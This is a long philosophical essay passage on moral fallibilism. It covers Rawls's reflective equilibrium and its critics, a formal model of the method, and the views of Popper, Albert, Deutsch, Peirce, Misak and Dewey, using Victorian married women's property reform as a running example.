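Rawls wrote that "even the judgments we take provisionally as fixed points are liable to revision". In his argument, a person may still reject an otherwise plausible account of a fair choice simply because it would permit religious persecution. But such judgments have this authority only because people are more confident of them than of any theory that conflicts with them, and that could change. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniels reported that Rawls thought it possible, though highly unlikely, that someone might formulate moral principles so compelling that people would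 prefer them to all their earlier judgments.

Rawls wrote that an equilibrium "is not necessarily stable", because a person might look again at the conditions of the imaginary choice or come across particular cases that lead her to revise her judgments. Even a careful person can face either, since nobody can consider everything. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls said of the full survey of principles and arguments that "it is doubtful whether one can ever reach this state". The book compares his principles with a few familiar alternatives, which he said brought people closer to the ideal without achieving it. There may also be better principles that nobody has proposed. Dewey made much the same point about ways of living, but on Rawls's account a person can lose her equilibrium just by reading a good objection, without trying anything out.

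In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975), Rawls wrote that someone who took the process to its limit would seek "the conception, or plurality of conceptions" that survived rational consideration of all feasible alternatives and all reasonable arguments for them. So he did not promise a single answer even at the limit. He added that people cannot actually carry the process that far.

Rawls later applied reflective equilibrium to whole societies in his "Reply to Habermas" (1995). He calls an equilibrium "general" when every citizen has reached wide equilibrium, taking into account the reasoning and arguments of every other, and all affirm the same conception of justice. Powell, in *Rawls, Democracy, and Ideology*, quotes Rawls as calling this "a point at infinity we can never reach". On Powell's reading, Rawls offered his own principles as a conjecture that citizens would have to judge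 in discussion over time.

Rawls claimed that every equilibrium people actually reach rests on a partial survey of the arguments, so something outside the survey could upset it. This may never happen, since a person might reach an equilibrium at thirty and never hear a reason to leave it. No new argument could upset the equilibrium of someone who had considered every argument, but she would have no obvious way of telling that her survey was complete. And if DePaul is right that experience can properly change a person's moral views, even a complete survey of arguments would not make her equilibrium final, since people keep having new experiences.

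### Knight's example

Knight argues that Rawls's rule of discarding hesitant judgments can change the result. Suppose that principles P and Q give different verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone agrees weakly with all ten of P's verdicts. She also agrees with one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence, and has no confidence in Q's other nine. If she discards her hesitant judgments before she starts, only the firm one remains, and Q is the only principle that fits it. If she keeps them all, P fits her judgments in nine of the ten cases and seems the better match.

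Knight says only that P is better at first sight, because one very firm judgment might outweigh many weak ones. Knight gives no numbers, but if the firm judgment counts as 1, each of the ten weak ones counts as 0.3, and the weights simply add, P scores 3 and Q scores 1. If each weak judgment counts as only 0.05, P scores 0.5 and Q wins even when nothing is left out. The two tie when a weak judgment counts as a tenth, or as a ninth if the person drops the one weak judgment that conflicts with her firm one. So leaving out the weak judgments reverses the result only when they are numerous or strong enough to have won, but a person who leaves them out at the start never finds out whether they would have.

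T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that people may reasonably begin with the judgments they are confident about, so long as they aim to account for the rest eventually. That would answer most of Knight's objection. But confidence is often a poor guide to which judgments matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels some attraction to equality and liberty but is unsure about both. If he discards the judgments he is unsure of, he loses his best chance of changing his mind.

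### The method applied to married women's property

Suppose a married member of Parliament in the 1850s wants to reach reflective equilibrium about wives' property. He believes that marriage should unite husband and wife in sympathy and that the law should protect wives. He also believes that a man who deserts his wife has no claim on her later earnings, and that a husband should control his family's property.

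The member's belief in a husband's control does not qualify as a considered judgment, because he benefits from it. But a wife who thinks she should keep her wages benefits too, so the same condition would exclude her judgment. If it applied to everyone, only the few people with no stake in marriage law could settle the question. The condition makes better sense as a check on the member's own starting point, which leaves him free to treat what wives say as evidence. Rawls is brief about this, writing that other people's opinions serve "only to clear our own heads". Knight goes further and would have the member find out how the matter looks to people in other positions and societies, and try to explain why they disagree with him.

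In narrow equilibrium the member can keep coverture almost intact. He holds that the law should treat a married couple as one person, adds an exception for deserted wives, as Parliament did in 1857, and finds that his principle now fits nearly everything he believes.

To reach wide equilibrium, he has to compare coverture with the civil law's separate estates and with the marriage settlements that richer families used. He also has to consider the reformers' claim that spouses can sympathise fully only as legal equals, which is partly a factual claim about marriage and serves as a background theory. If he comes to believe this claim, his own commitment to sympathy counts against coverture, and he has to give up his belief about a husband's control.

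The member might resist by saying that women cannot manage money. Daniels's independence constraint then requires him to ask why he believes this. If his only reason is that husbands ought to be in charge, the claim adds nothing to the judgment he began with. If he looks for other evidence, he will have to explain why the law let single women and widows manage their own property.

The example shows how a person can give up a principle that fits his judgments well once he considers rival principles. But Parliament did not reason like a single person, and its votes do not show that any member had consistent principles. Hindsight also makes it easy to supply the member with the arguments that won. A man who believed on religious grounds that marriage made two people one flesh could have considered all the same arguments and still supported coverture.

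### A formal model

Philosophers described the method loosely for decades, until Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a model that a computer can run. In the model, an imaginary agent has a list of sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open, and a list of arguments that link some of them to others. The sentences she currently accepts or rejects are her commitments. Her theory is a set of principles, drawn from the same list, from which further sentences follow.

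The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three counts. "Account" measures how well the theory's consequences match her commitments. "Systematicity" is higher when a few principles have many consequences. "Faithfulness" measures how close her commitments remain to her initial ones. These aims conflict because a simple theory will often fit badly, and she can improve the fit by abandoning what she first believed. Whoever runs the model decides how much weight each gets. In the model, the dispute between conservative and radical versions of the method is therefore partly about how much weight to give faithfulness.

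The agent starts with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that scores best with them. She then keeps the theory and chooses the commitments that score best with it, and alternates between the two steps until neither changes anything. DebateLab@KIT, Betz's research group, reports that in this model she necessarily reaches such a point.

The agent must eventually stop revising because there are finitely many combinations of commitments and theory. Seven sentences, each accepted, rejected or left open, allow 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, and the number of possible theories is also finite. She makes a change only if it raises her score, so she can never return to a combination she has left. Mathematicians call the place where such a process stops a fixed point, a term unrelated to Rawls's provisional fixed points.

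The guarantee depends on the lists staying the same. If someone gives the agent a sentence about a case she had not considered, or an argument that derives an unwelcome consequence from her theory, a different combination may score best, and she would then have to revise again. Rawls expected such additions to upset equilibria. So the model supports him more than it may seem to. It shows that a person can finish adjusting a given stock of views and arguments, but not that she will ever have the full stock.

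Beisbart and colleagues also report that mutual adjustment can improve an agent's commitments, as defenders of the method had claimed. But they measure improvement by standards a computer can apply, and commitments can improve by those standards without being morally better. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) have since tested formal models of this kind numerically in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Such tests can show how the procedure behaves under different settings, but not whether the score measures the right things.

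### Does the method only tidy up prejudice?

Some of the best-known critics of reflective equilibrium distrust the moral judgments it starts from. The philosopher R. M. Hare wrote that the beliefs being balanced might all have come from prejudice, and that no amount of reflection could make them a solid basis for morality. Peter Singer suggested that people's particular moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. Richard Brandt asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" He argued that coherence adds nothing unless some of the beliefs are credible to begin with.

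Brandt's objection is the most general, and Knight has two replies. The first is that a judgment that survives the removal of obvious distortions is at least a little more likely to be true than one that nobody holds. This reply is weak, because it rests largely on the possibility that moral truth depends in some way on what people believe on reflection. His better reply is that Brandt offers no observations that could show what is right or wrong, and without them every method has to start from what somebody believes.

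Hare and Singer's more practical criticism is right about narrow equilibrium, in which the member of Parliament keeps coverture and adds an exception. But wide equilibrium lets him use Singer's own claims as a background theory. If he learns that a conviction comes from a custom that has lost its purpose, he has the kind of explanation Rawls thought would undermine his confidence in it. Daniels's independence constraint stops him from inventing a theory to protect the conviction. DePaul adds that he need not argue his way out of a prejudice, since getting to know the people it concerns may do more. Knight combines these remedies and admits that a prejudice that survives them all will stay, which he thinks is true of every method in ethics.

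There is some evidence that reflection is less effective than these replies imply. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral puzzles influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. People who know about such effects can try to correct for them, for instance by taking the cases in a different order, but this is hard to do without knowing which judgments were affected and in which direction.

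Powell points to a problem that is harder for an individual to correct, which is that institutions shape the convictions citizens use to judge those same institutions. Coverture did this very effectively because girls and boys grew up in households organized around it. Rawls relied on this effect, since he hoped that life under just institutions would teach citizens to support them. Powell concludes that for reflection to do more than confirm a society's basic ideals, the society has to encourage criticism of them, and that this is in tension with teaching people those ideals for the sake of stability.

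Reflective equilibrium does more than make people's prejudices consistent, but only for those who come across something that upsets their equilibrium. Whether they do depends at least as much on whom they meet and what they read as on how carefully they think.

### More than one equilibrium

Two people can follow the method conscientiously and reach different equilibria. So can one person, depending on where she starts or the order in which she considers things. Rawls accepted this in 1971 and set it aside. He later called the study of such equilibria "a kind of psychology", which does not assume objective moral truths.

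The philosopher David Copp objected that a person's judgments may change while the relevant facts stay the same, so reflective equilibrium offers a "drifting" standard of justification. Knight replies that Copp does not explain why drift is a defect. If one moral view were indisputably better than its rivals, people would do well not to drift away from it, but no view is. A moral realist, who believes in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, can hold that reflective equilibrium justifies beliefs without guaranteeing their truth, so a person may reasonably hold a false belief while she knows of nothing more plausible. This reply works only if people change their minds for reasons, so Knight excludes changes that come from charisma or pressure to conform.

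Other critics, including D. W. Haslett and Joseph Raz, object that the method does not tell people what to believe. Knight grants that coherence alone cannot, because two packages of judgments, principles and background theories could each be perfectly coherent and still contradict each other. If a person accepts one of them after full reflection, her only further argument for it is that she believes it, and someone else could go through the same process and choose the other. Knight concludes that the method rests partly on foundations, which are the judgments people actually hold, but that these are uncertain and people should rely on them only until they have good reason to replace them. Haslett and Raz wanted a way to decide between the packages without relying on anyone's judgment, and Knight thinks none exists in ethics.

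Daniels was more hopeful. He thought people might converge as their equilibria became wider, and tentatively suggested that convergence could be evidence of objective moral truth. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives some reason for doubt. It models a community in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium. Even with numerous constraints on how the individuals deliberated, it was surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Real people may converge more easily, because they can invent new principles and persuade one another in ways a simple model leaves out, or less easily, because they are stubborn. But the result counts against assuming that citizens who each reason well will end up agreeing, and it makes Rawls's caution about a shared equilibrium look sensible.

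Scanlon advises people who have reached different equilibria to trace their disagreement back to its source. They may have begun with different judgments, considered different principles, or made different choices along the way. Each can then ask whether the other chose better. If both still stand by their own choices, Scanlon would say that their views may be equally justified. He denies that this is relativism, because that verdict is no less objective than the verdict that one view is better. Often, though, one of them will find that the other considered something she missed, and she will have to start adjusting her views again.

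## How do Popper and his followers treat moral standards?

A person seeking reflective equilibrium starts from judgments she trusts. Popper thought that inquiry starts from a problem. Someone proposes a solution, others try to find out what is wrong with it, and their criticism usually leaves everyone with a new problem. Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, wrote this as a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

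P₁ is the original problem, TT is a tentative theory, EE is the elimination of errors through critical discussion, and P₂ is the new problem. People should propose several theories for the same problem where possible, and criticise each of them. The decisive question about a theory is how well it solves P₁. Popper also thought that people could judge progress by how much P₂ differs from P₁. If P₂ is only P₁ in another form, the theory has done little more than shift the difficulty.

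Popper also applied the schema to living things. A species has to reproduce, but solving that problem can create another, because parents and offspring that stay close together may suffocate one another. The species may then develop a way of scattering its young.

Dewey and Rawls thought a moral view might have to change for other reasons, such as a change in circumstances or the discovery of a better alternative. Popper's schema adds another reason, which is that a successful solution can have side effects. This is weaker support for fallibilism than it may seem, because a solution can have troublesome side effects without having been a mistake. Popper also claimed only that criticism usually leads to new problems, so the schema does not prove that inquiry never ends.

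Popper wrote little about ethics as such. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he complained that he could recall almost nothing good in the literature of ethical theory apart from a few works by Plato, Kant, Schiller and Schopenhauer. He would therefore say only that values emerge together with problems. Something has value if it helps to solve a problem, whether or not anybody appreciates it. Clean water was valuable to villagers long before they knew that dirty water gave them cholera. Popper thought that nobody could derive values from facts, but that once people put a value into words, they can ask whether it really is one and whether, say, kindness ranks above justice. He also thought that two ways of life may be incompatible, almost as two theories can be, even if nobody has noticed.

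### Proposals and propositions

Popper's fullest discussion of moral standards is an addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he wrote in the early 1960s after long discussions with his student William Bartley. A blog on critical rationalism summarises it, with long quotations, in *Facts, Standards and Truth*. Popper argued against what he called relativism, a term he defined more broadly than most philosophers do now. In *Addenda*, he used it for the theory that the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because nobody can tell which theory is nearer to it.

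In the main text of the book, Popper separated facts from decisions. In the addendum, he instead distinguished propositions, which state what is the case, from proposals to adopt a policy or standard. He changed the words to remind readers that people can discuss both rationally.

When a country adopts a rule that everyone must drive on the left, it creates that rule. But physicists who adopt a hypothesis about gravity don't create a fact about gravity, because the hypothesis was already true or false.

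Blackstone's doctrine that husband and wife are one person in law records a standard that judges had adopted, although it looks like a proposition. Judges could create this legal unity by applying the rule, but they could not create the sympathy between spouses that its defenders expected, because whether spouses sympathise with each other is a question of fact.

Adopting a standard doesn't make it a good one. Popper held that whenever people face a fact they may be able to change, they can ask whether it complies with certain standards. He thought this was very different from asking whether they like it, since their likes and dislikes are also facts they can evaluate. This helps with a problem Dewey faced, that a way of living can shape people's responses to it. Popper could treat a wife's contentment with coverture as one more fact to evaluate. He still had to explain how people should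 evaluate it, and his remarks on the sources of moral knowledge are the beginning of an answer.

### Why no source of moral knowledge has authority

According to Popper, philosophers who wanted a secure basis for ethics usually appealed to either feeling or practical reason. Feeling included pleasure and pain, as well as a moral sense that perceives right and wrong somewhat as the eye perceives colour. Popper thought that people can learn from several sources but that none of them is an authority, and he said the same of observation in science.

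People first learn standards by imitation, and at first they usually take them to be fixed. Later they learn by trial and error, from what goes wrong when they act. Popper believed that people also have something like an intellectual intuition, which makes them feel, "most convincingly", that they see the truth. He thought they could hardly do without it, but that it often led them astray "in the most dangerous manner".

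This position is sensible, but if a person needs her intuitions and they are often wrong, she has to work out when to trust them. Popper advised treating them like theories and reconsidering them when someone raises a problem or objection. But the objection will often rest on another intuition. He could reply that two people can correct their intuitions more easily than one person can alone, because each can notice what the other has missed. That is true only if their upbringings differ enough for them to make different mistakes.

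Popper expected critics to say that he was still a relativist, since he had not established any absolute moral standard. He replied that having one would not help in practice, because an opponent could refuse to accept it: "You cannot force anybody by arguments to take arguments seriously". This shows that even a perfect standard would not persuade everybody. But a person may also want one to find out whether her own view is right, and Popper's reply offers her only criticism as a way to do that.

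### Blueprints and repairs

Popper gave the same kind of advice about politics. In *Utopia and Violence*, he argued that Utopianism defeats itself, though he found its reasoning all too attractive. On this view, an action is rational only if it serves some end, so a rational politician must first decide what an ideal society would be like. She then needs a blueprint of that society and a plan for reaching it.

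No science can choose between ideal ends, so people with different blueprints will disagree rather as people with different religions do, and argument will not always settle the matter. A blueprint also takes a long time to carry out, and the plan makes sense only if the planner keeps the same aim throughout. But people's ideas are likely to change during a period of great social change, and what looked desirable at the start may look less so later. If the planner changes her aim, the steps she has already taken may lead away from the new one. To prevent this, she has to stop people from changing their minds, and Popper thought that would take propaganda, the suppression of criticism and, in the end, violence.

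Popper's argument is most persuasive to anyone who agrees with Dewey that people learn about their ends by pursuing them, since a planner can't revise her ends and still follow her blueprint. But the argument doesn't show that she must resort to force, and Popper claimed only that violence was likely. She could hold elections and abandon the blueprint when voters tired of it, accepting that many sacrifices had been wasted.

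Popper also had an argument about the limits of knowledge, which doesn't depend on anyone being willing to use force. Social changes have effects that nobody foresees, and larger changes have more of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a reform alters many institutions at once, planners cannot work out which change caused which effect. They end up improvising, and if they have silenced their critics, they don't hear what has gone wrong. Popper instead recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers pick a particular problem such as unemployment, change one institution, see what happens and adjust it, much as engineers improve a machine through small changes. If a reform turns out badly, people have some chance of noticing and reversing it before the damage spreads.

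Popper supported some ambitious reforms. He wanted everybody to have a minimum income, and saw no reason why an international court and police force should not suppress aggression between states. He noted that people had once thought it impossible for a state to suppress crime without tyranny. So size alone can't distinguish a reform from a blueprint. Popper's other test, whether a reform aims at removing an evil or realising an ideal, depends on how people describe it. One person might describe a law as abolishing poverty, and another might describe the same law as creating an equal society.

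The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Popper wrote *The Open Society*, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal planning. The full horrors of Soviet rule were not yet widely known, and he was reluctant to criticise an ally against fascism. He later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism. If Popper could see planning on that scale as piecemeal, other people will find it hard to tell piecemeal from utopian reform while it is still under way.

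Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, also thinks the distinction is hard to maintain and traces the difficulty to Popper's idea of rationality. If reason in politics is like engineering, people can use it to work out how to reach an end but not which end to choose. Popper needs reasons for choosing ends too, and Cornelissen argues that his strict separation of facts from decisions leaves him unable to account for them, which puts him in danger of "decisionism", the view that people's ultimate aims rest on sheer decision. Popper did insist that argument could be very helpful in choosing aims, and renaming decisions "proposals" emphasised this. Whether his position allows it depends on what it means to argue against a proposal.

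### Misery before happiness

Popper advised governments to work against definite evils, such as poverty, disease, war and illiteracy, and to leave the pursuit of happiness to private effort. One of his reasons was that a suffering person makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He also did not think that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain, or that planners could justify the misery of one generation by the happiness of a later one.

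Popper also thought that people can agree more easily about evils than about ideals. Those who suffer from poverty can describe it, and others can check what they say, but people know ideal societies only from "our dreams and from the dreams of our poets and prophets". He compared this with science, where he thought people eliminate false theories rather than establish true ones.

Philosophers call the general idea negative utilitarianism. In a well-known objection, R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) argued that a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to do it, since that would prevent all future suffering. The objection misses much of what Popper meant, because he offered his advice as a recipe for public policy, not as the whole of morality. But it shows that the recipe needs other standards, including one that forbids killing people who would rather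 live. Popper's own standards of freedom and reasonableness would supply that prohibition, and he didn't derive either from the reduction of suffering.

### The method applied to married women's property

The reform of married women's property fits Popper's schema fairly well, because each Act solved one problem and exposed another. After the Act of 1857 protected deserted wives, people could ask why a husband who stayed at home could still spend his wife's wages. After the Act of 1870 secured her wages, it was harder to explain why most of her other property should go to him, and the Act of 1882 dealt with that. By Popper's measure, the early Acts achieved more than they may have seemed to, because they had turned a problem about bad husbands into one about marriage law.

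Parliament also proceeded piecemeal. It passed the three Acts over twenty-five years, without a blueprint of the ideal marriage, and could observe the effects of each before it passed the next. But the later Acts were not easy to reverse. Once wives had relied on the new law to buy houses or start businesses, repealing it would have taken something away from them. Small reforms can become permanent in this way, and supporters of reforms that give people rights usually want them to last.

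The order of the reforms supports Popper's claim that people agree most easily about plain evils. A defender of coverture could vote for the first Act without changing his view of marriage, because he could still think that a man who deserted his wife had behaved badly and should not profit from it. Later reforms depended on the idea that husband and wife should be equals. A woman whose husband managed her property kindly might not have been miserable, and people needed that idea to see that the law wronged her. Popper would call it an abstract good and tell reformers to be wary of it, but without it they would have had no reason to go beyond protecting wives from bad husbands. Ideals influence what people recognise as an evil, so reformers cannot simply deal with the evils first and leave the ideals until later.

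### Hans Albert's trilemma

The German philosopher Hans Albert (1921–2023) made critical rationalism more systematic and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extended it to social and political theory. He is best known for arguing in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968) that nobody can finally justify anything.

Suppose someone says that a husband should control his family's property, and a critic asks why. He answers that every household needs a single head, and she asks why again. He now has only three options. He can go on giving reasons forever, which nobody can do. He can argue in a circle, for instance by saying that a household needs a single head because a husband should be in control. Or he can stop at some reason and declare that it needs no support because it is obvious, or natural, or the will of God. Albert thought that such a stop was arbitrary, and that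 calling the stopping point self-evident turned it into a dogma. He named this argument the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron in the tall story who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

The argument works against any moral view, including the view that wives should own their wages, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Albert concluded that people should give up the demand for a final justification and compare how well rival views stand up to criticism.

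Some philosophers reply that circles and stopping places aren't always bad. Rawls's method lets principles and judgments support each other, which is a kind of circle, but a Rawlsian claims only that the result is the most reasonable view available for now. The trilemma doesn't undermine that claim. It is a problem for people who say their stopping place is beyond criticism, and a person who finds it obvious that cruelty is wrong can stop there without claiming that the belief is beyond criticism.

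Karl-Otto Apel, another German philosopher, argued that some norms escape the trilemma because anyone who argues, even against him, already accepts certain rules, such as treating the other person's arguments as worth answering. They can't deny these rules in an argument without undermining it. This is a good reason to think that people who argue are committed to some norms, but it gives people who prefer not to argue much less reason to accept them. Popper had already conceded that arguments cannot force anyone to take arguments seriously.

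Albert also proposed what he called bridge principles to explain how facts can count against a moral rule even though nobody can deduce a rule from facts alone. The most familiar is that "ought" implies "can". If psychologists find that no human being can care for every stranger as much as for their own children, then a rule requiring people to do so is open to criticism. Another is that a rule should not depend on things that have no place in what people otherwise know about the world. A food taboo loses its support if people observe it only to avoid angering gods they no longer believe in. Albert regarded the bridge principles as open to criticism too. They make factual discoveries relevant to ethics, but chiefly by eliminating rules that nobody could follow or that rest on a factual mistake. These two principles don't count against coverture, which people could follow and could defend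 without any belief that science has since refuted.

### Deutsch on unlimited moral progress

The British physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic than either Popper or Albert. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people can go on improving their knowledge without limit, including their moral knowledge. He thinks problems are inevitable but soluble. He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid if they know how, and concludes that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge.

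Deutsch judges an idea by whether it gives a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the yearly absence of the goddess Persephone, but a story about any other god would have explained it equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis is harder to alter. Deutsch thinks moral ideas can explain things too, so people can criticise them in the same way. Blackstone's claim that the law restricted a wife for her own protection does badly on this test, since a person could say the same about almost any restriction on almost anyone.

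Deutsch claims that unlimited progress is possible, but he doesn't forecast that morals will improve, because he agrees with Popper that nobody can predict future knowledge. He also doesn't think improvement is easy. In his view, most societies have suppressed new ideas, and only those with traditions of criticism have kept making progress.

Deutsch's claim that lack of knowledge causes all evils is the hardest part of his theory to accept. Coverture lasted for centuries although English lawyers knew of alternatives. The men who made the law gained from it. Deutsch could answer that nobody yet knew how to persuade those men, or how to design a Parliament that would listen to women. But if every failure to act counts as not knowing how to get people to act, the claim fits whatever happens, and Deutsch himself rejects such explanations as too easy to vary.

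The fact that people can always improve a moral view also doesn't mean they can improve it without limit. Someone who halves her remaining errors every year improves forever, but she makes almost all of her progress in the first ten years. Deutsch, like Popper, expects each solution to lead to deeper problems, which makes it more plausible that large improvements will remain possible. Neither proves that this will be so in ethics.

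### What could refute a moral standard?

The main objection to treating ethics in this way is that moral theories can't be tested by observation as scientific theories can. A single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, but observing broken promises doesn't count against the theory that people ought always to keep their promises, because that theory is about what people should do, not what they do.

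Popper did not claim that people refute moral standards by observation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first applied his standard of rationality, refutability, only to science. He later decided that this standard was too high for other subjects, where he asked only that people criticise their ideas and answer criticism. This can be a very weak requirement, since members of a religious sect may discuss their doctrines critically for years without ever doubting the sect's basis. Popper's student Joseph Agassi therefore suggested that critical rationalists have to distinguish effective from ineffective criticism. In ethics, that means saying what could show that a standard is mistaken.

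Part of the logic of refutation carries over to ethics. The judgment that a particular wife, deserted by her husband, should keep her earnings contradicts the rule that a husband should always control his wife's earnings, just as a black swan contradicts the theory that all swans are white. No number of happy marriages could prove the rule. But people come to accept the judgment differently from how they come to accept that a swan is black.

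Observation is not an authority in science either, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Popper's view that every test of a theory ends with a "basic statement", a report that something is present at a certain place and time, which scientists decide to accept. Experience may lead them to accept the statement but can't justify it. Popper compared the decision to a jury's verdict, which people treat as true although a court may later quash it. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, not because they have reached solid ground.

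Rawls's considered judgments can serve in ethics as Popper's basic statements do in science, but they are less secure. Astronomers with rival theories will normally agree on the position of a planet, whereas people with rival moral views often disagree about the cases that are supposed to decide between them. People may also have learned their judgments from the rule they are testing.

Critics can therefore look for other faults in a standard, such as inconsistency. A rule may conflict with another rule that the same people accept, or with their judgments about particular cases. This kind of criticism depends less on further standards than any other, since it needs little more than logic and the assumption that rules should not require people to do incompatible things. But it shows only that some rule or judgment must change, and people can often remove the conflict by adding an exception,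 as Parliament did for deserted wives. A standard that is cruel but consistent would also pass this test.

People can also criticise a standard for its unwanted consequences, and here they do use observation. If a rule's defenders predict that it will make marriages happier, evidence about marriages can show that they are wrong. But that evidence counts against the rule only if we also hold that unhappy marriages are bad, which is a further standard. Popper acknowledged this when he said that his own argument that Utopian politics leads to violence "will appeal only to those who hate violence". Someone who loves violence can accept the argument and conclude that he should support Utopianism.

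A standard can also fail to solve the problem it was meant to solve, which Popper called the decisive point about any theory. This is often the most effective criticism, because the critic judges people by standards they already hold. If coverture produced neither sympathy between spouses nor protection for wives, many of its defenders had reason to give it up by their own standards. The critic must still share their view of the problem, or at least know what it is. A standard can also solve a problem that nobody should have set out to solve, as coverture did if its only purpose was to put one person in charge of each household.

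Criticism of a moral standard nearly always relies on other standards, which are open to criticism too. This makes the criticism easier to evade, though it does not make it arbitrary, just as the need for basic statements does not make physics arbitrary. A defender of coverture who learns that it does not produce sympathy may say that it was really meant to keep order, and if it turns out not to keep order either, he may find another purpose for it. Scientists can rescue a theory in the same way, by adding assumptions after it fails a test. Popper's remedy was to make scientists agree before a test which results would count as refuting the theory.

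People can do something similar in ethics. A member who voted for the Act of 1870 could have said beforehand that he would reconsider if husbands took their wives' wages by threats, which would have made it harder for him to change his reasons later. A campaigner who thought a wife had a right to her wages might not have named any such result, but she could still have said which arguments would change her mind, such as a proof that her principle would also let a parent keep all his earnings while his children went hungry. If she could think of no result or argument that would count against her view, she was not holding it critically in Popper's sense, even if it was correct.

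## Is there a right answer nobody can certify, or no final answer at all?

Critics can show that a moral standard is mistaken without knowing which standard is right. The reformers of 1882 did not need a complete theory of marriage to see what was wrong with coverture. Fallibilists disagree about whether there was a correct arrangement for Parliament to find or only a series of problems to solve.

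### Peirce and the long run

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed that an idea's meaning lies entirely in the practical effects people expect from its object. To call a thing hard, for example, is to say that many other things will not scratch it. Applying this rule to reality, he concluded that real things affect people only by causing beliefs. To explain reality, he therefore had to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones.

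Peirce based his account of truth on the way scientists come to agree. One astronomer might measure the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a physicist by an experiment on earth. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves his method. Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

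Peirce thought that everyone could agree on something false. Human perversity might postpone agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. The claim would still be false, because another species that investigated for long enough would reach a different opinion. So universal agreement could not show that people had reached the end of inquiry.

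In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce called the expectation that investigators will eventually agree a "great hope". He thought it "unphilosophical" to suppose that any clear question would resist investigation for ever, and pointed out that until recently nobody had expected to learn what stars are made of. That example shows only that some questions that seemed hopeless could be answered. If a question would divide investigators however long they went on, it has no true answer on Peirce's definition of truth.

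This possibility matters more in ethics than in physics. Peirce thought a force outside scientists' minds carried them to the same conclusion, whatever they wanted to believe. The speed of light, for example, is the same for everyone who measures it. Nobody has identified anything that plays this role so plainly in disputes about marriage or property.

### Misak's version

The philosopher Cheryl Misak keeps Peirce's link between truth and inquiry but drops his talk of fate. Her *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000) applies this link to moral beliefs. On her account, a true belief is one that inquiry could not improve, because no experience or argument would defeat it.

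In Misak's sense, a belief is true if it would stand up to everything anyone could bring against it, so we don't need to imagine a day when inquiry ends and everybody agrees. The belief that a wife should own her wages may already be true in this sense, but the people who hold it can't be certain that it is, since they haven't heard every future argument.

If the arguments for couples sharing their property and for keeping it separate held up equally well, Misak could say that each is a good reason not to insist on the other arrangement. She could add that the belief nobody could improve is that either arrangement is acceptable. That would be a final answer, although it would not settle which one a couple should choose.

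It is harder to say what defeats a moral belief. If an argument defeats a belief whenever it makes people give the belief up, a clever demagogue could turn a truth into a falsehood. If only good arguments count, Misak needs to explain what makes them good. Part of her answer is that anyone who claims that a moral view is true is obliged to respond to experience and argument, including other people's. A defender of coverture would then have had to listen to what wives told him, though this doesn't settle how much weight he should have given it.

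### What Popper, Rawls and Dewey expected

Popper held that truth does not depend on inquiry. The summary of his addendum in *Facts, Standards and Truth* describes truth as a regulative principle, an aim that guides inquiry although nobody can establish that they have reached it. Suppose every trace of how many people dined at a certain house in 1765 has perished. Peirce had to hope that enough investigation would still recover the number, while for Popper there is a number whether or not any investigation could find it. Popper also defended the idea of absolute error. A claim can be simply false, so people can learn that they were wrong and get nearer the truth without knowing how far away it is.

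Popper's belief in right answers that nobody can certify is much better founded for facts than for values. He relied on Tarski's definition of truth, which applies to statements that either fit the facts or don't. A standard does not describe a fact, and Popper himself stressed that people create standards by adopting them. He could say that the idea of a right standard guides moral criticism in much the way that truth guides science, but he had nothing like Tarski's definition to support the comparison.

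Rawls thought that people could only approach the ideal of having considered every principle and argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason why the task may keep growing. An argument against utilitarianism may lead someone to propose a modified version, which prompts new arguments and then further versions. If studying one argument usually brings two more to light, a person's list of arguments left to study grows as she works through it. She may still be getting closer to the ideal, because the later arguments may concern smaller matters. But she can't measure her progress by counting the arguments she has studied, and Rawls's belief that comparing a few familiar theories brings people closer to the ideal depends on whether he chose important ones.

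Dewey thought there was no final answer about how to live for people to approach. He could still call Peirce's definition of truth the best he knew, as he did in a footnote to his *Logic* (1938), because the two positions concern different questions. Investigators might agree for ever that a certain log would have held a certain walker, but Dewey thought that people change the question of how to live by answering it. When they act on a value judgment they alter their circumstances, and also their characters, because conduct strengthens some dispositions and weakens others. A wife who managed her own property after 1882 gained experience that the law had denied her mother, and she may have expected different things from marriage as a result. If she then asked what a good marriage was, she was asking about a different kind of marriage from her mother's, and she was a somewhat different kind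 of person.

### Progress without a destination

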